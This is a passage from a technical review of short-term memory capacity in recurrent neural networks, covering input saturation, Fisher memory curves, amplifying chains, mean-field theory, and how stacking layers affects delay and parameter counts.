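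**Small inputs.** An input contributes at most b_max σ to any unit, where b_max is the largest input weight in absolute value. Adding up everything that can remain from earlier inputs, no unit's state can exceed √N b_max σ/(1 − ‖A‖). If

σ < δ(1 − ‖A‖)/(√N b_max)

then every unit stays in the stretch where φ changes nothing. The network is exactly linear, and with random weights its capacity is N. This is the small-signal argument again, except that here the approximation has no error at all.

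**Large inputs.** No unit's state exceeds 1 in size, so the old state contributes at most √N ‖A‖ to any unit. The new input contributes at least b_min σ, where b_min is the smallest input weight in absolute value, which must not be zero. If

σ > (√N ‖A‖ + D)/b_min

the input overwhelms whatever the old state contributes and drives every unit to 1 or −1. The whole network then has only two possible states, one for each sign of the present input. The readout recovers that input perfectly, so MC_0 = 1. Earlier inputs have no influence on the state, so every other MC_k is 0.

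The two thresholds can be far apart. For a network with 30 units, ‖A‖ = 0.95, input weights between 0.5 and 2, δ = 0.1 and D = 3, the capacity is guaranteed to be 30 if σ is below about 0.0005 and 1 if σ is above about 16. The proof does not determine the capacity between these values. In simulations with 30 units and three kinds of random matrix, Ballarin and colleagues find that the capacity falls to 1 in every case as σ grows. When σ is small, only some kinds of matrix give a capacity close to 30 in practice, for the same numerical reasons as in linear networks.

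How much does the result depend on its simplifications? The small-input half extends to any bounded input, as the paper notes. The large-input half is more delicate, because tanh never becomes completely flat. Consider two tanh units with inputs x_t of 1 or −1, multiplied by a scale s:

p_t = tanh(s x_t)

q_t = tanh(s x_t + 0.5 p_{t−1})

At s = 5 both units are nearly saturated, but the magnitude of q_t is about 0.99997 when the last two inputs agree and 0.99975 when they differ. Subtracting the right multiple of p_t from q_t leaves an exact copy of the previous input, scaled down by a factor of more than 9,000. In exact arithmetic the capacity is therefore 2 at every scale. At s = 20 a computer rounds both magnitudes to 1, and the measured capacity is 1. For a real tanh network, then, the drop to 1 results from finite precision. Ballarin and colleagues reasonably cite this kind of rounding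 to justify their flat activation function.

It also matters that the inputs take only two values. If they are instead spread evenly between −σ and σ, a strongly saturated unit with no recurrence outputs little more than the sign of the present input. The sign accounts for only 75 per cent of the input's variance, so the capacity is about 0.75. This is below the lower bound of 1 that the paper gives for all such networks. Gonon and colleagues prove only that the capacity can't be negative.

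Ballarin and colleagues conclude from their two papers that memory capacity has no practical value. It is nearly always N for linear networks, so it can't be used to rank them, and for nonlinear networks it depends on the scale of the input as much as on the network. This is a convincing argument against using the total to compare architectures, but it goes too far if it also covers the individual MC_k, since the two rings with factors of 0.99 and 0.9 have the same total and very different uses. When the task fixes the input distribution, the capacity at that scale is also a definite number, and Ballarin and colleagues accept that it may offer some insight there. The upper bound of N remains informative because it holds for every nonlinearity and input scale.

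### Memory traded for nonlinear processing

A saturated unit that outputs the sign of its input recovers 75 per cent of the input's variance. The missing quarter corresponds to the output's correlation with nonlinear functions of the input. *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* (2024) describes a generalized measure, the information processing capacity, that counts these correlations too. To compute it, one trains the readout to reproduce past inputs as well as their squares, cubes, products and so on, adjusted so that no two of the target functions are correlated. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, suitable targets are products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of uncorrelated polynomials.

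For the sign unit, the linear function contributes 0.75 of the total of 1, the cubic polynomial 0.11, and the fifth-degree polynomial 0.04. Polynomials of higher odd degree contribute the rest.

In any network that gradually forgets its starting state and has no unit that is a linear combination of the others, the capacities for a complete set of such functions add up to exactly N. The geometry is the same as for the bound on memory, except that the functions now account for all the variance of the state, not only the linear part. So the equality also holds for nonlinear networks once the measure includes everything they compute. Because the total is fixed, any capacity used for nonlinear functions is unavailable for plain memory.

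The trade-off doesn't explain the collapse to 1 under large two-valued inputs, because the total processing capacity also falls to 1. With these inputs, all the units are copies of one another up to sign, so they violate the condition on linear combinations, and the network loses capacity instead of converting it.

Inubushi and Yoshimura show the trade-off between memory and nonlinearity with a task that varies the two separately. The network must output sin(ν x_{t−τ}), where τ sets how far back it must remember and ν sets how strongly the function curves over the range of the inputs. They compare linear and tanh networks of 100 randomly connected units, each with a linear readout and the best settings found for it. The tanh network does better when the function curves strongly and the delay is below about four steps. The linear network does better when the function is nearly straight and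 the delay is longer. Since a tanh network becomes linear for small signals, the comparison is partly between two operating ranges of the same system.

Tracing a small change in one input through the later states shows why nonlinearity harms memory. In a linear unit, the change shrinks by the same factor for every input sequence, so a fixed readout weight can undo the shrinkage. In a tanh unit, the factor depends on all the other inputs, so no fixed weight can undo the shrinkage for every sequence.

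One remedy is to mix linear and nonlinear units. Adding a few linear units to a tanh network considerably improves its performance on some tasks.

### One number per unit in trained networks

All these results allow for random weights, and training might find a better way to store inputs. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) tested this on six architectures, including ordinary tanh networks, the GRU and the LSTM. Each network was given a random vector of 64 numbers and trained to reproduce it some steps later, with an extensive automated search for good training settings. Networks with fewer than 64 units per layer always made errors, while those with 64 or more reconstructed the vector almost perfectly. For every architecture, the error followed the curve expected if a network with n units keeps n of the vector's 64 dimensions.

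So trained nonlinear networks held about one real number per unit, the same as a linear network. This doesn't contradict the input-scale theorem, since training can make the input weights small enough to keep the units out of saturation. The task was also easier than Jaeger's, because the network had to remember a single vector rather than a stream of inputs, each of which disturbs the traces of earlier ones.

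Collins and colleagues doubted that this limit matters much in practice. Gates use parameters, so an ungated network has more units than a gated one with the same number of parameters. If memory for inputs limited performance, the ungated networks should have done better, but all the architectures performed about equally well on tasks such as predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. These results come from the small networks and tasks of 2016 and may not hold for tasks that require exact recall over long sequences.

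### Sparse inputs and nonlinear decoders

The limit of N also depends on the readout being linear. If the unit h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t starts at zero and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, its state becomes 1.625, or 1.101 in binary, which gives the inputs in reverse order. A decoder that reads binary digits can recover every input from this one number while there is enough precision, even though the unit's memory capacity is 1. Each further input needs another bit, so in double precision the unit can hold only about 50 inputs, and any noise greatly reduces that number.

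A less fragile gain is possible when most inputs are zero. In *Short-term memory in neuronal networks through dynamical compressed sensing* (2010), Ganguli and Sompolinsky study linear networks whose input is nonzero only a fraction f of the time. Among all the input histories that could have produced the present state, their decoder selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours histories with few nonzero inputs. This method, compressed sensing, recovers a long but mostly zero signal from a small number of measurements. A history of 1,000 steps with f = 0.01 contains only about ten nonzero inputs, so about twenty numbers, giving the time and size of each, would describe it.

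Memory is measured as the delay at which the reconstruction error reaches half of its eventual maximum. Calculations that treat the traces of different inputs as unrelated random vectors give a delay that already exceeds N steps at f = 0.1 and grows roughly as N/(f log(1/f)) as f becomes small. Simulations of recurrent networks with orthogonal matrices, slightly scaled down for stability, match these predictions well. The scaling needs tuning because traces that fade too fast are lost, and traces that linger interfere with those of newer inputs.

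With a linear readout, the limit of N would still apply to the same networks, even for sparse inputs. The choice of A also matters more with the new decoder. In theory, random Gaussian and orthogonal matrices both reach a memory capacity of N, but Ganguli and Sompolinsky find that the Gaussian matrix is much worse for sparse inputs. Many of its eigenvalues are close to zero, so large parts of each input's trace fade within a few steps, and the remaining traces of different inputs are too similar for the decoder to tell apart.

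## How long does a memory last when the network is noisy?

A noise-free linear network of N units can hold N past inputs, however faint their traces, but noise inside the network can make the faintest traces unreadable. Stronger recurrent weights don't automatically help, because the recurrence carries old noise forward along with old inputs. How long an input stays readable depends on how much the network can amplify inputs relative to noise.

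### The Fisher memory curve

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, gave this question an exact form for linear networks. They add noise to the update:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t + z_t

Here z_t is fresh Gaussian noise, independent across units and steps, with variance ε in each unit. The input is one number per step, and B is a vector of length 1. After k steps, an input of 1 has left the trace A^k B in the state. Noise from j steps ago has passed through A j times, so all the noise in the state has covariance εC, with

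C = I + A Aᵀ + A² (A²)ᵀ + …

Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in an unknown quantity alters the distribution of what we observe. The Fisher memory curve applies this to the input from k steps ago, observed through the present state:

J(k) = (A^k B)ᵀ C⁻¹ (A^k B)

The information itself is J(k)/ε. If we know all the other inputs, the best unbiased estimate of this one has a variance of ε/J(k).

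For a single unit, J(k) equals the noise-free capacity MC_k, so it again sums to 1 over all delays. With a = 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.01, we can estimate the present input with a standard error of 0.23 and the input from ten steps ago with a standard error of 0.66.

Ballarin and colleagues point out that a linear network's curve J(k) doesn't depend on the inputs, so it describes the network alone. In a saturating network, J(k) generally varies with the input sequence.

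### Normal matrices: a total of 1 at any size

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Symmetric matrices, orthogonal matrices and rings of identical connections are all normal. A network with such a matrix separates into modes whose noise is independent. If a mode has eigenvalue λ and receives a share b² of the squared input weights, it contributes

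b² (1 − |λ|²) |λ|^(2k)

to J(k), which adds up to b² over all delays. The shares add up to 1, so the total memory is 1 for every stable normal network, whatever its size, eigenvalues or input weights. In the slides for his talk *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli describes this as a constraint on the signal-to-noise ratio. A normal network can spread the ratio that the input had on arrival over many delays, but it can't increase the total.

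Noise therefore removes almost all the benefit of size from a ring of 100 units with a factor of 0.99. Its memory capacity is 100 without noise. When noise is added, J(k) is 0.020 for the present input and 0.0027 for the input from 100 steps ago, and it sums to 1 over all k. An orthogonal matrix preserves both the input traces and the noise at full strength. If a network with this kind of matrix starts from a known state and runs for n steps, the noise variance in each unit grows to nε, and J is 1/n for each of the n inputs.

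Most nonnormal networks also separate into modes, but their eigenvectors are not at right angles, so the noise in different modes is correlated. A readout can use this correlation to cancel some of the noise.

Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, gives a short proof that a network can gain memory in this way for some input directions only by losing it for others. The memory summed over N perpendicular input vectors is the trace of C⁻¹ times the sum of all the A^k (A^k)ᵀ. That second sum is C, so the total is the trace of the identity matrix, which is N. The average over input directions is therefore exactly 1 for every matrix, and the memory for any one direction cannot exceed N. In a normal network, it is 1 for every direction. Lee also proves that every nonnormal matrix, run for two steps, has at least one direction with memory above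 1 and one with memory below 1.

Being nonnormal doesn't guarantee a large gain. Lee built networks of 32 units by unequally stretching the coordinates of orthogonal matrices. When the largest stretch was 10 times the smallest, the best direction typically had a total memory of 4.3. When it was 100 times the smallest, the best direction had 7.7, far below the ceiling of 32, and the worst had 0.0008.

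### A chain of amplifiers

The clearest example of a large gain is a row of N units in which the input enters the first unit and each unit passes its content, multiplied by a gain g, to the next. All the eigenvalues are zero, and the signal leaves the far end after N steps, so the chain is stable at any gain. After k steps the signal sits in unit k + 1 with size g^k. That unit holds its own fresh noise plus noise from every unit before it, so

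J(k) = g^(2k) / (1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g^(2k))

| Gain | Total memory, 100 units | Total memory, 1,000 units | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.5 | log N |
| 1.1 | 19 | 176 | proportional to N |

At a gain of 0.9 the signal fades while each unit adds new noise. At a gain of 1 the signal keeps its size and the noise builds up, so J(k) = 1/(k + 1). At a gain of 1.1 the chain amplifies the signal and the accumulated noise equally, but the noise added by each new unit is smaller relative to the amplified signal. J(k) therefore levels off at 1 − 1/g², or 0.17. With a very large gain, J(k) stays close to 1 along the whole chain, and its total over the chain approaches N.

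The total memory depends on where the input enters the network. In a chain of 100 units with a gain of 1.1, an input that enters at the last unit is mixed with noise that the whole chain has amplified, and the total memory is about a billionth.

Every linear network needs amplification of this kind to exceed a total of order 1 by much. Let s_m be the length of the trace A^m B. At each step some of the fresh noise falls exactly along the trace, and from then on it evolves just as the signal does, so no readout can separate the two. Noise that joins a trace of length s_m contributes a variance of ε/s_m² to the estimate of the input. Adding up these contributions gives an upper limit for any network:

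J(k) ≤ 1 / (1/s_0² + 1/s_1² + … + 1/s_k²)

The chain attains this limit exactly. In a normal network the trace can never grow beyond its original length unless the network is unstable.

These results all assume that the noise is independent from one step to the next. Noise that changes slowly reduces memory less. *How noise affects memory in linear recurrent networks* (2024) proves that noise whose power falls with frequency f as 1/f, or faster, reduces memory only slightly in infinitely large linear networks, whatever its intensity.

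Chains also have an advantage in nonlinear networks, although the evidence there concerns interference between inputs more than noise. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics*, ran noise-free networks of 100 units with an activation function that flattens only for negative values. A linear readout recovered old inputs better from a chain than from a random orthogonal network. The chain applies the nonlinearity to each input separately, whereas the orthogonal network first mixes inputs from different times.

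They then used both kinds of matrix as starting points for training. One task was to reproduce ten numbers from the start of a sequence 500 steps long. A run succeeded if it reduced the error to half that of a random baseline. Of the 462 runs that started from a chain, 46 succeeded. None of the runs that started from an orthogonal or identity matrix did, although there were more of them. Training from a chain was still unreliable, with a 10 per cent success rate, but the ranking agrees with the linear theory. According to Lee, no one has yet tested whether trained nonlinear networks also learn to feed their inputs in along the best directions.

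### The square-root limit

A chain of 100 units with a gain of 1.1 has to represent its oldest signal at about 12,500 times its original size, which no saturating unit can do. Ganguli and colleagues therefore asked how much memory is possible if every unit has a finite range and the network stays within that range, where the units are approximately linear. They found that total memory can grow no faster than the square root of N.

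A short calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose that the inputs are independent with variance 1, and that a unit stays in its linear range only if its mean squared activity is at most 1. For the whole network this means

s_0² + s_1² + s_2² + … ≤ N

The first k + 1 of these squared lengths average at most N/(k + 1), so their reciprocals average at least (k + 1)/N and add up to at least (k + 1)²/N. Putting this into the limit above gives

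J(k) ≤ N/(k + 1)²

J(k) also can't exceed 1, because s_0 = 1. Adding up the smaller of the two limits at each delay shows that the total of J(k) over all delays is at most about 2√N. For 10,000 units, this total is at most about 200, and J for the input from 1,000 steps ago is at most 0.01.

Ganguli and colleagues approach the limit by copying the signal into more units, which amplifies it without making any single unit more active. Layer k of their fan-out chain has about k units, and each unit takes roughly the average of the previous layer through connections of strength about 1/k. Averaging over more units also reduces the effect of fresh noise. A chain with L layers needs about L²/2 units, so with N units the number of layers grows as √N. Their example has 135 layers and about 9,000 saturating neurons. If each neuron has an intrinsic time scale of 10 milliseconds, the sequence remains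 in the network for 1.35 seconds.

The information in such a chain does still fall, though slowly. If every unit takes an exact average, the noise variance in layer k's average is ε(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k), and J drops from 1 in the first layer to 0.18 in layer 135. This version therefore falls short of the square root by a logarithmic factor.

### Units that correct errors

Toyoizumi (2012), in *Nearly extensive sequential memory lifetime achieved by coupled nonlinear neurons*, found that saturation can extend memory as well as limit it. His network is also a chain of layers, with n units in each of L layers, so N = nL. Each unit averages the outputs of the previous layer, adds its own noise of standard deviation σ, and applies a saturating function such as tanh(βx). The input at each step has a fixed size and is either positive or negative, and the aim is to recover its sign from the last layer.

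The gain here is the slope at zero of the map from one layer's average to the expected average of the next. If the gain is below 1, the average decays towards zero, and adding units to each layer doesn't prevent this. If the gain is above 1, the map has two stable values, one positive and one negative. With β = 2 and σ = 0.3, they are about 0.9 and −0.9.

Suppose noise lowers a layer's average from 0.9 to 0.7. The next two layers have expected averages of about 0.81 and 0.87, so most of the error is gone after two steps. A linear chain with a gain of 1 would carry the whole error to the end, along with the error from every other layer.

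A mistake now requires noise large enough to push a layer's average past zero in one or a few steps. Leaving out constants, the probability of this is about e^(−n) per layer, because the noise in an average of n units has a variance proportional to 1/n. The chance that it never happens in N/n layers is roughly

exp(−(N/n) e^(−n))

To keep this chance fixed as N grows, n must grow as log N, so the number of layers grows as N/log N. A more careful bound gives a lifetime of about (z²/2) N/log N, where z is the size of the pull back towards the stable value relative to the noise of a single unit. Toyoizumi calls this lifetime "nearly extensive", meaning nearly proportional to N.

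He checked the scaling on units that output only 1 or −1. The average of a layer of n such units has only n + 1 possible values, so he could compute the distribution in the last layer from powers of a small matrix, without sampling. He chose the n that allowed the longest chain with at least 90 per cent correct answers. For networks of up to a million units, the lifetime was about 1.1 N/log N at σ = 0.4 and 0.25 N/log N at σ = 0.6. At a million units, these formulas give roughly 80,000 and 18,000 steps, while √N is 1,000.

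This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ganguli and colleagues, because Toyoizumi drops their assumption that the units operate in the linear part of their range. Here the linear theory understates what nonlinear units can do. The Fisher memory curve would not capture the effect either, because it measures sensitivity to small changes in the input. The chain preserves the difference between inputs of 1 and −1 but almost erases the difference between 1 and 1.1.

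The error-correcting chain gives up precision, because a single chain carries at most one bit about each input. Storing I bits per step takes parallel chains, which reduces the lifetime to the order of (N/I)/log(N/I). To compare designs on graded inputs, Toyoizumi fed Gaussian inputs into three networks of equal size and measured how much information reached the last layer. The networks were the fan-out chain, a chain of equal layers with the gain tuned to 1, and an error-correcting chain of equal layers with β = 2. With tanh units and σ = 0.1, the first two designs, which are nearly linear, did better in small networks, and the error-correcting design did better above about 500 units. At σ = 0.2, the error-correcting design did best at every size. When he replaced tanh with a function that is exactly linear up to a hard cut-off, the chain with tuned gain stayed ahead at σ = 0.1 up to the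 largest networks tested, about 10,000 units.

Toyoizumi also found that the square-root design is fragile. The slope of tanh is 1 only at zero, so any noise lowers the average slope below 1. At σ = 0.1 the gain is about 0.99, and a small signal shrinks to roughly a quarter of its original size over 135 layers. The lifetime of an untuned chain therefore eventually stops growing with N. Square-root growth requires adjusting β to the noise level, whereas the error-correcting chain needs only a gain comfortably above 1.

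Toyoizumi found a similar result in a simulation with more realistic neurons. The simulation had ten chains of 20 layers, with 4,000 integrate-and-fire neurons in total, which sum their inputs and spike when the total reaches a threshold. Most input pulses reached the last layer about 100 milliseconds later with their timing well preserved, and this did not depend on finely tuned connection strengths.

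### Random networks of tanh units

These gains depend on a carefully arranged network. Toyoizumi notes that memories in a simple network of randomly connected nonlinear neurons had lasted only on the order of log N. For large random networks, physicists can calculate the effect of saturation using mean-field theory. Each unit receives many small inputs from the others, and their sum behaves like Gaussian noise. The statistics of that noise must be consistent with the activity it produces, and this condition reduces the equations for N coupled units to an equation for one unit.

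Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias (2016), in *Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks*, solve such a model in continuous time. The units apply tanh, the random weights have variance g²/N, and every unit receives its own fluctuating input. The signal is the component that all units receive equally, and the rest acts as noise. For a linear readout, the memory integrated over all delays is

M = (σ²/c) / √(1 − g² u²)

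in units of the fraction of neurons that the readout uses. Here σ² sets the strength of the input, c is the variance of a unit's activity, and u is the average slope of tanh over that activity.

For linear units, u = 1 and c = σ²/√(1 − g²), so M = 1 for every g below 1. Stronger connections therefore move memory to longer delays without increasing the total, much as in a normal network. For tanh units, M is at most 1, so saturation doesn't raise the total here, unlike in Toyoizumi's chain.

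Saturation changes which connection strength is best. In a linear network, the part of the memory that comes from the connections, rather than from the slow response of single units, rises until g reaches 1 and the network becomes unstable. In the driven tanh network, that part peaks at a larger g, where linearisation at any single moment already predicts instability. Small disturbances grow briefly, but the directions in which they can grow keep changing, so they eventually die out. Memory is best between the onset of this local instability and the onset of chaos, which occurs at g = 1.48 when σ² = 0.125. Stronger connections carry the signal further, but they also increase the network's own fluctuations, which mask the signal and reduce the average slope of tanh. Schuecker and colleagues add that this intermediate range doesn't exist in the comparable discrete-time model, so the result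 may not apply to networks that update in steps.

Their theory treats the nonlinearity of the units in full, at any input strength, and assumes linearity only in the readout. It neglects correlations between units, which is accurate only if the readout uses few of them. Takasu and Aoyagi (2025), in *Neuronal correlations shape the scaling behavior of memory capacity*, show that a shared input makes the units' states weakly correlated, with a strength of order 1/√N. Once the readout uses on the order of √N units, these correlations noticeably slow the growth of memory capacity, because each extra unit partly repeats information from the others. A theory without correlations wrongly predicts that capacity grows in proportion to the number of units read. Saturation is not the only cause of the slowdown. When the slope in Takasu and Aoyagi's formula is set to 1, the slowdown remains if the units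 are noisy, whereas noise-free linear units each increase the capacity by one.

Random networks with more structure need a more detailed description. In *Information dynamics and Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion* (ICML 2026), Haodong Qin and Tatyana Sharpee divide a network into interacting populations and use mean-field theory to track the Fisher information that passes between them. Mean-field theory allows for nonlinear units. But Fisher information describes responses to small changes in the input, so the theory is still linear in those changes, though not in the activity itself.

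Qin and Sharpee find that reliable memory in such networks requires a largest eigenvalue magnitude near 1, but that this is not sufficient. The input and the readout must also align with the directions in which activity is stable. So memory in nonlinear networks, as in linear ones, depends on where the input enters as well as on the eigenvalues. The eigenvalue condition can't hold for every network, since a long chain retains inputs for N steps even though all its eigenvalues are zero. It is more plausible for networks of a few large populations, where a signal soon passes through all of them if there is no feedback. Their poster, *Understanding Memory in Neural Networks Through Fisher Information Diffusion*, shows that information decays fast in a network of two populations without feedback. Networks whose initial weights were set by their rule trained faster and were more accurate than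 networks with standard random initial weights, both on a copying task and on handwritten digits presented as sequences.

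## Does stacking layers lengthen memory?

Stacking linear layers in a feedforward network doesn't let it compute anything new, because applying two matrices in turn is the same as applying their product. A stack of linear recurrences also computes only a linear function of its inputs, but it doesn't reduce to one recurrence of the same width. Suppose two single units each multiply their state by 0.9 at every step, and the second takes the first's state as its input. An input of 1 to the first unit then produces a response of (k + 1) 0.9^k in the second after k steps, which rises from 1 to a peak of 3.87 after eight or nine steps. No single unit can do this, since its response changes by the same factor at every step.

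The stack does reduce to a wider layer. Let the first layer follow h_t = V₁ h_{t−1} + U₁ x_t and the second g_t = V₂ g_{t−1} + U₂ h_t. Substituting the first update into the second gives

g_t = V₂ g_{t−1} + U₂V₁ h_{t−1} + U₂U₁ x_t

so both new states depend linearly on both old states and the input. In general, L layers of width n behave like one layer with nL units. Lizaire and colleagues prove that the single layer is the more flexible of the two, since some layers with nL units have states that no such stack can reproduce.

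The eigenvalues of the combined layer are those of V₁ and V₂, so stacking adds no slower modes. *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory* (2023) points out that the memory of a linear stack still decays exponentially. After 100 steps, the pair of units above retains only 0.003 of an input, although this is 101 times as much as a single unit retains.

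### A delay line cut into pieces

Lizaire and colleagues measure memory by the longest delay at which a network can reproduce its input exactly. A single layer of width n does best as a shift register, whose last unit holds the input from n − 1 steps ago. For a deeper network, they join several registers end to end. With two layers of three units, the states are

(x_t, x_{t−1}, x_{t−2}) and (x_{t−2}, x_{t−3}, x_{t−4}).

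The value x_{t−2} appears twice because the second layer reads the first layer's new state within the same time step. Each layer therefore adds n − 1 steps of delay, and L layers reach a delay of L(n − 1).

No other choice of weights allows a longer delay. To copy its input p steps later, the network must hold the latest p + 1 inputs at every step. On average, one input also crosses each of the L − 1 boundaries between layers at every step, occupying a unit on both sides. The nL units must therefore hold p + L values, which gives p ≤ L(n − 1).

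This argument assumes that each input sits in a unit of its own. Lizaire and colleagues defend the assumption in a footnote, arguing that spreading an input over several units would waste space. That is plausible but not quite a proof, since linear networks often store inputs as overlapping mixtures. A little algebra avoids the assumption. If the input is x_t = z^t, where z is a large number, a delay of p steps multiplies it by z^(−p). A layer multiplies it by z(zI − V)⁻¹U, whose entries are z times a fraction with a denominator of degree n. The whole stack therefore multiplies it by z^L times a fraction with a denominator of degree nL. For the result to be z^(−p), the fraction must equal 1/z^(p+L), so p + L can't exceed nL.

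Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Depth on the Expressivity of Deep Linear State-Space Models*, get the same number for diagonal matrices. They prove that L layers of width n can reproduce any single layer of up to L(n − 1) + 1 units, but not every layer with one more.

The last layer can reach further back in time without holding more. Gonon and colleagues' bound limits the memory capacity of a linear readout from its n units to at most n, however many layers lie below. In the example above, the second layer loses the two newest inputs and gains two older ones. Work on echo state networks is consistent with this. *Short-term Memory of Deep RNN* (Gallicchio, 2018) finds that higher layers have longer memory spans even before any training of the recurrent weights. However, *Analysis of Memory Capacity for Deep Echo State Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) calculates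 that networks connected in series have a smaller memory capacity than a single shallow one.

### Fewer parameters, more units

Each layer has an n-by-n recurrent matrix and n constants. Each layer after the first also has an n-by-n matrix for what arrives from below, while the first needs only n weights for its single input. The total is (2L − 1)n² + (L + 1)n parameters. For a delay of 24 steps, the smallest networks are:

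| Layers | Width | Total units | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 675 |
| 2 | 13 | 26 | 546 |
| 4 | 7 | 28 | 378 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 276 |

Adding layers takes fewer parameters than widening a single layer, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only in proportion to the number of layers. Stacking does take a few extra units, since each boundary between layers duplicates a value.

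Lizaire and colleagues prove that when L layers of width n produce a delay of L(n − 1), any shallower network needs more parameters to produce the same delay, provided L is above one and n is at least 4. The proof sketch in their main text gives the delay as (L + 1)(n − 1), which L layers of width n can't produce, but the full proof uses L(n − 1), so the theorem stands. At smaller widths, adding layers may not save parameters. For example, a delay of 4 takes 36 parameters with two layers of width 3, but 35 with one layer of width 5.

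The saving also depends on counting every entry of a full matrix, including the zeros. Of the 625 recurrent weights in the 25-unit register, only 24 are nonzero. In a layer with a diagonal recurrent matrix, the number of recurrent parameters grows only in proportion to the width, so adding depth saves much less. Bao and colleagues conclude that depth and width are then roughly interchangeable, at least when counting only the nonzero weights that their construction uses.

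They find that depth helps in a different way, by allowing smaller weights. If the input and output weights of a single layer go up to c, an equivalent stack of L layers needs no weight above 2c^(2/(L+1)). For c = 1,000, this limit is 200 with two layers and 9.3 with eight. In their experiments, stacks of more but narrower layers learned a pure delay with less error. A version of S4 also classified handwritten digits more accurately when they divided its recurrence into several narrower ones, though it ran more slowly.

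### The copy bound for nonlinear units

The small-signal argument shows that the construction also works in tanh networks of the same widths. It does not establish the upper limit for those networks, because nonlinear units might store several inputs in one number.

However its units are divided into layers, a network with p units in total and a continuous update cannot accurately recall more than p arbitrary real-valued inputs. Suppose that the inputs lie between −1 and 1. If the network still has to output all of the first p + 1 inputs after receiving them, its state must determine every one of them. But by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of a cube in p + 1 dimensions to p numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. So two input histories, each the negative of the other, leave the network in the same state, and at some position one history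 has a 1 where the other has a −1. The network's output is the same in both cases, so its error is at least 1 in one of them, and its worst-case error is no better than if it always output 0.

A continuous recurrent network therefore needs at least p + 1 units to copy with a delay of p, whatever its nonlinearity and readout. A delay of 24 needs 25 units, so four layers of six units or eight layers of three are too few. The widths in the table are minimal for tanh networks too, and the trade-off is the same. If the delay doesn't divide evenly among the layers, the argument doesn't settle whether a nonlinear network could copy with one unit fewer per layer. It also doesn't cover discrete inputs such as characters, which a network can pack into the digits of one number if its precision is high enough.

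### What trained networks do

A network that can represent a delay may still fail to learn it. Lizaire and colleagues trained linear networks to copy five random numbers per step after a delay of 8 steps, using 10,000 sequences of 16 steps. A network built from five shift registers, one for each number, would need a width of 45 with one layer, 25 with two and 10 with eight. As the theory predicts, deeper networks reached zero error at smaller widths. Shallower networks did better than deeper ones with the same number of units, but worse than deeper ones with the same number of parameters.

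They then put tanh between the layers, kept each recurrence linear, and changed the target to sin(3x_{t−4}). As a control, they trained the same networks on sin(3x_t), which requires no memory. On the control, two layers did much better than one, and the two-layer network reached zero error with the fewest parameters. With the delay, every network did worse, but those with four or eight layers declined less, and the eight-layer network now needed the fewest parameters. Because the two tasks differ only in the delay, this is good evidence that depth still helps memory when there is a nonlinearity between layers.

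The evidence from language is harder to interpret. Lizaire and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in Tiny Shakespeare, 40,000 lines of Shakespeare's plays. In networks with tanh inside the recurrence, depth helped at almost every parameter count. They suggest that the task involves memorization, or some other ability that depth provides just as efficiently. The experiment can't rule out the second possibility because it has no memory-free control to separate the effect of memory from that of the added nonlinearity. S4 improved with depth when each layer kept the same number of features, but showed no clear benefit at a fixed number of parameters. Collins and colleagues found a storage limit of about one number per unit at every stacking depth they tried, which is another reason to doubt that depth adds storage.

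### Depth on the Long Range Arena

The Long Range Arena is a set of classification tasks on long sequences. Lizaire and colleagues trained S4 on four of them with two to eight layers, narrowing the layers as they added more so that the number of parameters stayed the same. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Layers | Retrieval | Images | ListOps | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 58.1 | 85.3 |
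| 3 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 61.5 | 93.3 |
| 6 | 91.0 | 89.8 | 61.6 | 96.2 |
| 8 | 91.2 | 89.1 | 61.5 | 96.7 |

In Retrieval, the network reads two scientific papers byte by byte and decides whether one cites the other. In Pathfinder, it reads a 32-by-32 image pixel by pixel and decides whether a dashed line connects two points. In Images, it identifies the object in a small photograph, and in ListOps, it computes the value of a nested expression. The results have no error bars, so the small differences in the Retrieval column may be noise, but the 11-point gain on Pathfinder is too large to dismiss.

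The theorem implies only that depth helps with some functions, so the benefit of depth should depend on the task. Almost any table of results would fit that prediction. Afterwards, Lizaire and colleagues proposed the more specific explanation that Pathfinder requires remembering all the paths in an image, whereas Retrieval requires only compressed information.

The network sizes are evidence against a shortage of units as the explanation. In the two-layer Pathfinder network, each layer has 484 features with 64 state numbers each, or about 31,000 numbers for an image of 1,024 pixels. In the two-layer Retrieval network, each layer has only 1,784 numbers for a document of 4,000 bytes. A shortage of units should have hurt performance on Retrieval instead.

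Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, offer partial support. They limited how far information could travel by training convolutional networks, which combine only neighbouring positions in each layer. On Retrieval, a network that could connect bytes no more than eight positions apart scored 90.3 per cent, close to S4's score. On Pathfinder, networks with a range of up to 90 pixels stayed near chance (50 per cent), and networks with a range of 180 reached 72 per cent. So Retrieval does need little long-range memory, and Pathfinder needs a good deal of range. But using distant pixels is different from having enough units to store them, and the extra layers may have helped on Pathfinder by adding nonlinear steps for following a path.

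### Products of inputs and states

Depth has another effect in networks that multiply their inputs by their state. In a second-order network, each new state value includes a weighted sum of products of one old state value and one input value. Without activation functions, this is an input-dependent linear recurrence. The simplest example is h_t = h_{t−1} x_t with h_0 = 1, which computes the product of all the inputs so far. A second layer of the same kind, fed by the first, produces

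x_1, then x_1² x_2, then x_1³ x_2² x_3

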